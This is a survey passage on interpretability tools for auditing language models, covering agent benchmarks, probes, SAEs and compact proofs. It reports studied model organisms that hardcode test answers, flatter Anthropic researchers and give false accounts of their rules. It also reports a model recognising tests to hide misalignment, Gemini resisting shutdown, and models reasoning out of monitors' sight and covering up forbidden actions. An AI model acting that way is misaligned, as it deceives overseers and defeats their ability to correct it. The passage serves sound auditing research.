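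Tools that use the model's activations helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on examples of evasion. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

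SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one model with this bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with text completion, and in as many with prefilling. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to tests, an SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, because a tool can produce relevant evidence that the agent fails to use.

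The SAE tool may also have had little to find, because it ran on 50 general prompts and some of the behaviours appear only in special circumstances. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback only to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped to detect this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The model's output revealed something about its training data, which the agent had no tool to search. This method may not work on a model whose flaw arose in a less concentrated way.

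### When the model's own explanation is unreliable

A tool that inspects a model's internals can appear useful in an audit when the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by varying the explanations their models learned to give. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten fields in each input. For example, a model might take a forbidden action only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. One third of the models learned to state their true rule, one third learned no explanation, and one third learned to give a false rule based on other fields.

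An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, sometimes together with one tool's output on the same inputs, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. When the model's explanations of its own answers were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The best of these was RelP, the scoring rule that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons. SAEs and circuit tracing with transcoders gave no reliable benefit.

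Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool responds to. Gradient scores mostly followed whether a field affected the decision, while the other tools mostly followed which field it was and its value, which the agent could already read in the input. For example, a "low oversight" feature is accurate on every input with low oversight, whether or not the model's rule uses that field. The dictionaries were also standard ones for the original Gemma model, so they may have lacked features for the new rules.

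The study also proves a limit on what any tool can add. If a tool's output carries I units of information (in nats) about the model's next answer, beyond what the examples and the explanation provide, then

greatest possible gain in accuracy = √(I / 2)

With I = 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points, and with I = 0 there is none. The same limit applies to an exact decomposition, so if the auditor learns nothing new from its parts about how the model will answer, the parts cannot improve the predictions.

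### Flaws that nobody planted

The results of these benchmarks depend heavily on how researchers planted the flaws. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared several training methods using four internal tools, and found that a method that made one flaw easier to detect often did not do so for other flaws, or with other tools or models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited models with planted clinical biases. All three internal tools helped the auditing agent find racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. A tool's success on one set of planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that it will find others.

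In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses from ordinary models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

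For each experiment, a second agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The agent could consult one of three tools: an SAE with labelled features, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe activations in words. The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than from the conversation alone. This held for both models tested and for agents from three companies.

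The tools' output changed the agent's predictions, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better, so there was no net gain. The output almost always included both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never how they were related. The verbal descriptions gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent had to guess the link from two concepts appearing near each other.

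Karvonen and colleagues only let the tools read activations, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations might run the experiment itself. So their result is not evidence against ablation or patching. It suggests that an auditor who wants to know why a model did something should edit the prompt first. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

### Known and unknown targets

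When auditors know what they want to detect, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of the model's activations. Researchers hoped that SAE features would make better inputs for probes, since a probe should need fewer examples if one of its inputs already represents the right concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested this on 113 datasets, including in settings chosen to be difficult for ordinary probes. SAEs looked promising at first, but Kantamneni and colleagues could get the same results by improving the ordinary methods.

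Newer SAEs have done little to change this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark at both layers tested, but is only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also expected probes built on SAEs to hold up better on unfamiliar data. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that this was mostly false. The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. A probe can't do this because someone has to choose and label its target. When there is a clear target, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

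AuditBench tests this defence fairly directly, because the agent did not know what it was looking for, and the results give the defence only limited support. The SAE helped the agent think of AI regulation, but generating more varied prompts worked better. SAEs may be more useful when prompts fail to bring out a behaviour, or when a researcher has time to look through many features, as the teams did in 2025.

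The DeepMind team's favourite example from a real audit used a simpler internal method. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This revealed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, although nobody could fully explain how the model recognised tests.

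### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Benchmarks measure whether an explanation helps an agent on a sample of cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proposes a test that covers every case. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a high minimum with little computation.

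Gross and colleagues used transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. The resulting proof gives the tightest possible bound on accuracy, but the method works for any model and requires no understanding of how this one finds the largest number.

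A shorter proof needs some idea of the mechanism. Suppose the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. If we ignore the order of the list, we can describe this with two tables of 64 × 64 entries. One shows how strongly the head attends to each number, and the other shows how each number affects the logits. We can then work with 8,192 entries instead of 16.8 million lists.

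However, we have to assume the worst about whatever we don't check. Suppose full attention to a number raises its logit by 10 relative to any other. If the head always gives the largest number at least 80% of its attention, the right answer leads by at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, even if the other 20% all goes to one wrong number. If we can guarantee only 45% for some lists, the lead could be as low as 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1. We must count those lists as possible errors, although the model may answer most of them correctly because its remaining attention is spread over several numbers.

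Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding made the proofs shorter. Shortening a proof can loosen its bound, as in this example, but how much depends on the explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for large errors there, so we can use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful the explanation is. Proof length also exposes lookup tables like those in earlier sections, because an account that treats every input separately may be exact, but checking it takes about as long as checking the model on every input.

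The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". Real weights never match a simple description exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that would allow a short proof to account for them. The proof therefore has to use the worst-case effect of these differences at each step, and the worst cases compound. Adversarial ablation of weight components is similarly pessimistic. Gross and colleagues suggest asking for guarantees about typical errors instead. They also failed to shorten much of the part of the proof about what the head copies, and the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the model.

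*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to assess causal explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Compact proofs can also help auditors show that a problem is absent. For example, a proof that a model errs on at most 2% of all lists rules out any hidden error term or interaction that would push the error rate higher. But such a proof requires an exact definition of an error. That is easy to give when the task is finding the largest number in a list, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deception.

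### Complete understanding or useful tasks

Anthropic and Google DeepMind once pursued a much more complete understanding of neural networks than their teams now prioritise. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to an accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

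Google DeepMind's team had changed course by the end of that year. It says that progress towards complete reverse engineering has been disappointing, and lists obstacles such as superposition, self-repair after ablation, and persistent approximation errors in trained dictionaries. The team now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in an experiment, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

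The team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and wants researchers to judge it by its results on tasks, not by approximation error. One objection is that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and their uses are nearly impossible to foresee. The team answers that researchers should set a time limit for exploration and then look for a prediction or task that would confirm their insight.

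Some researchers at the company Goodfire have become more optimistic about understanding whole networks. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata, who also worked on the 2020 study of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that networks mostly don't use superposition. He examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B and judged that roughly 90% had a single main function, while 2% to 4% appeared to mix unrelated ones. If this is right, neurons could serve as the parts of a decomposition, without a trained dictionary or an error term.

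*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that in another Goodfire experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance on a typical text. The result is weaker evidence about rare situations, which are often the ones that concern auditors, because a behaviour that almost never occurs hardly affects the average loss.

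Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

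Lindsey argues that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent, mostly because of how the models themselves behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors who rely on a model's words may therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort on these investigations.
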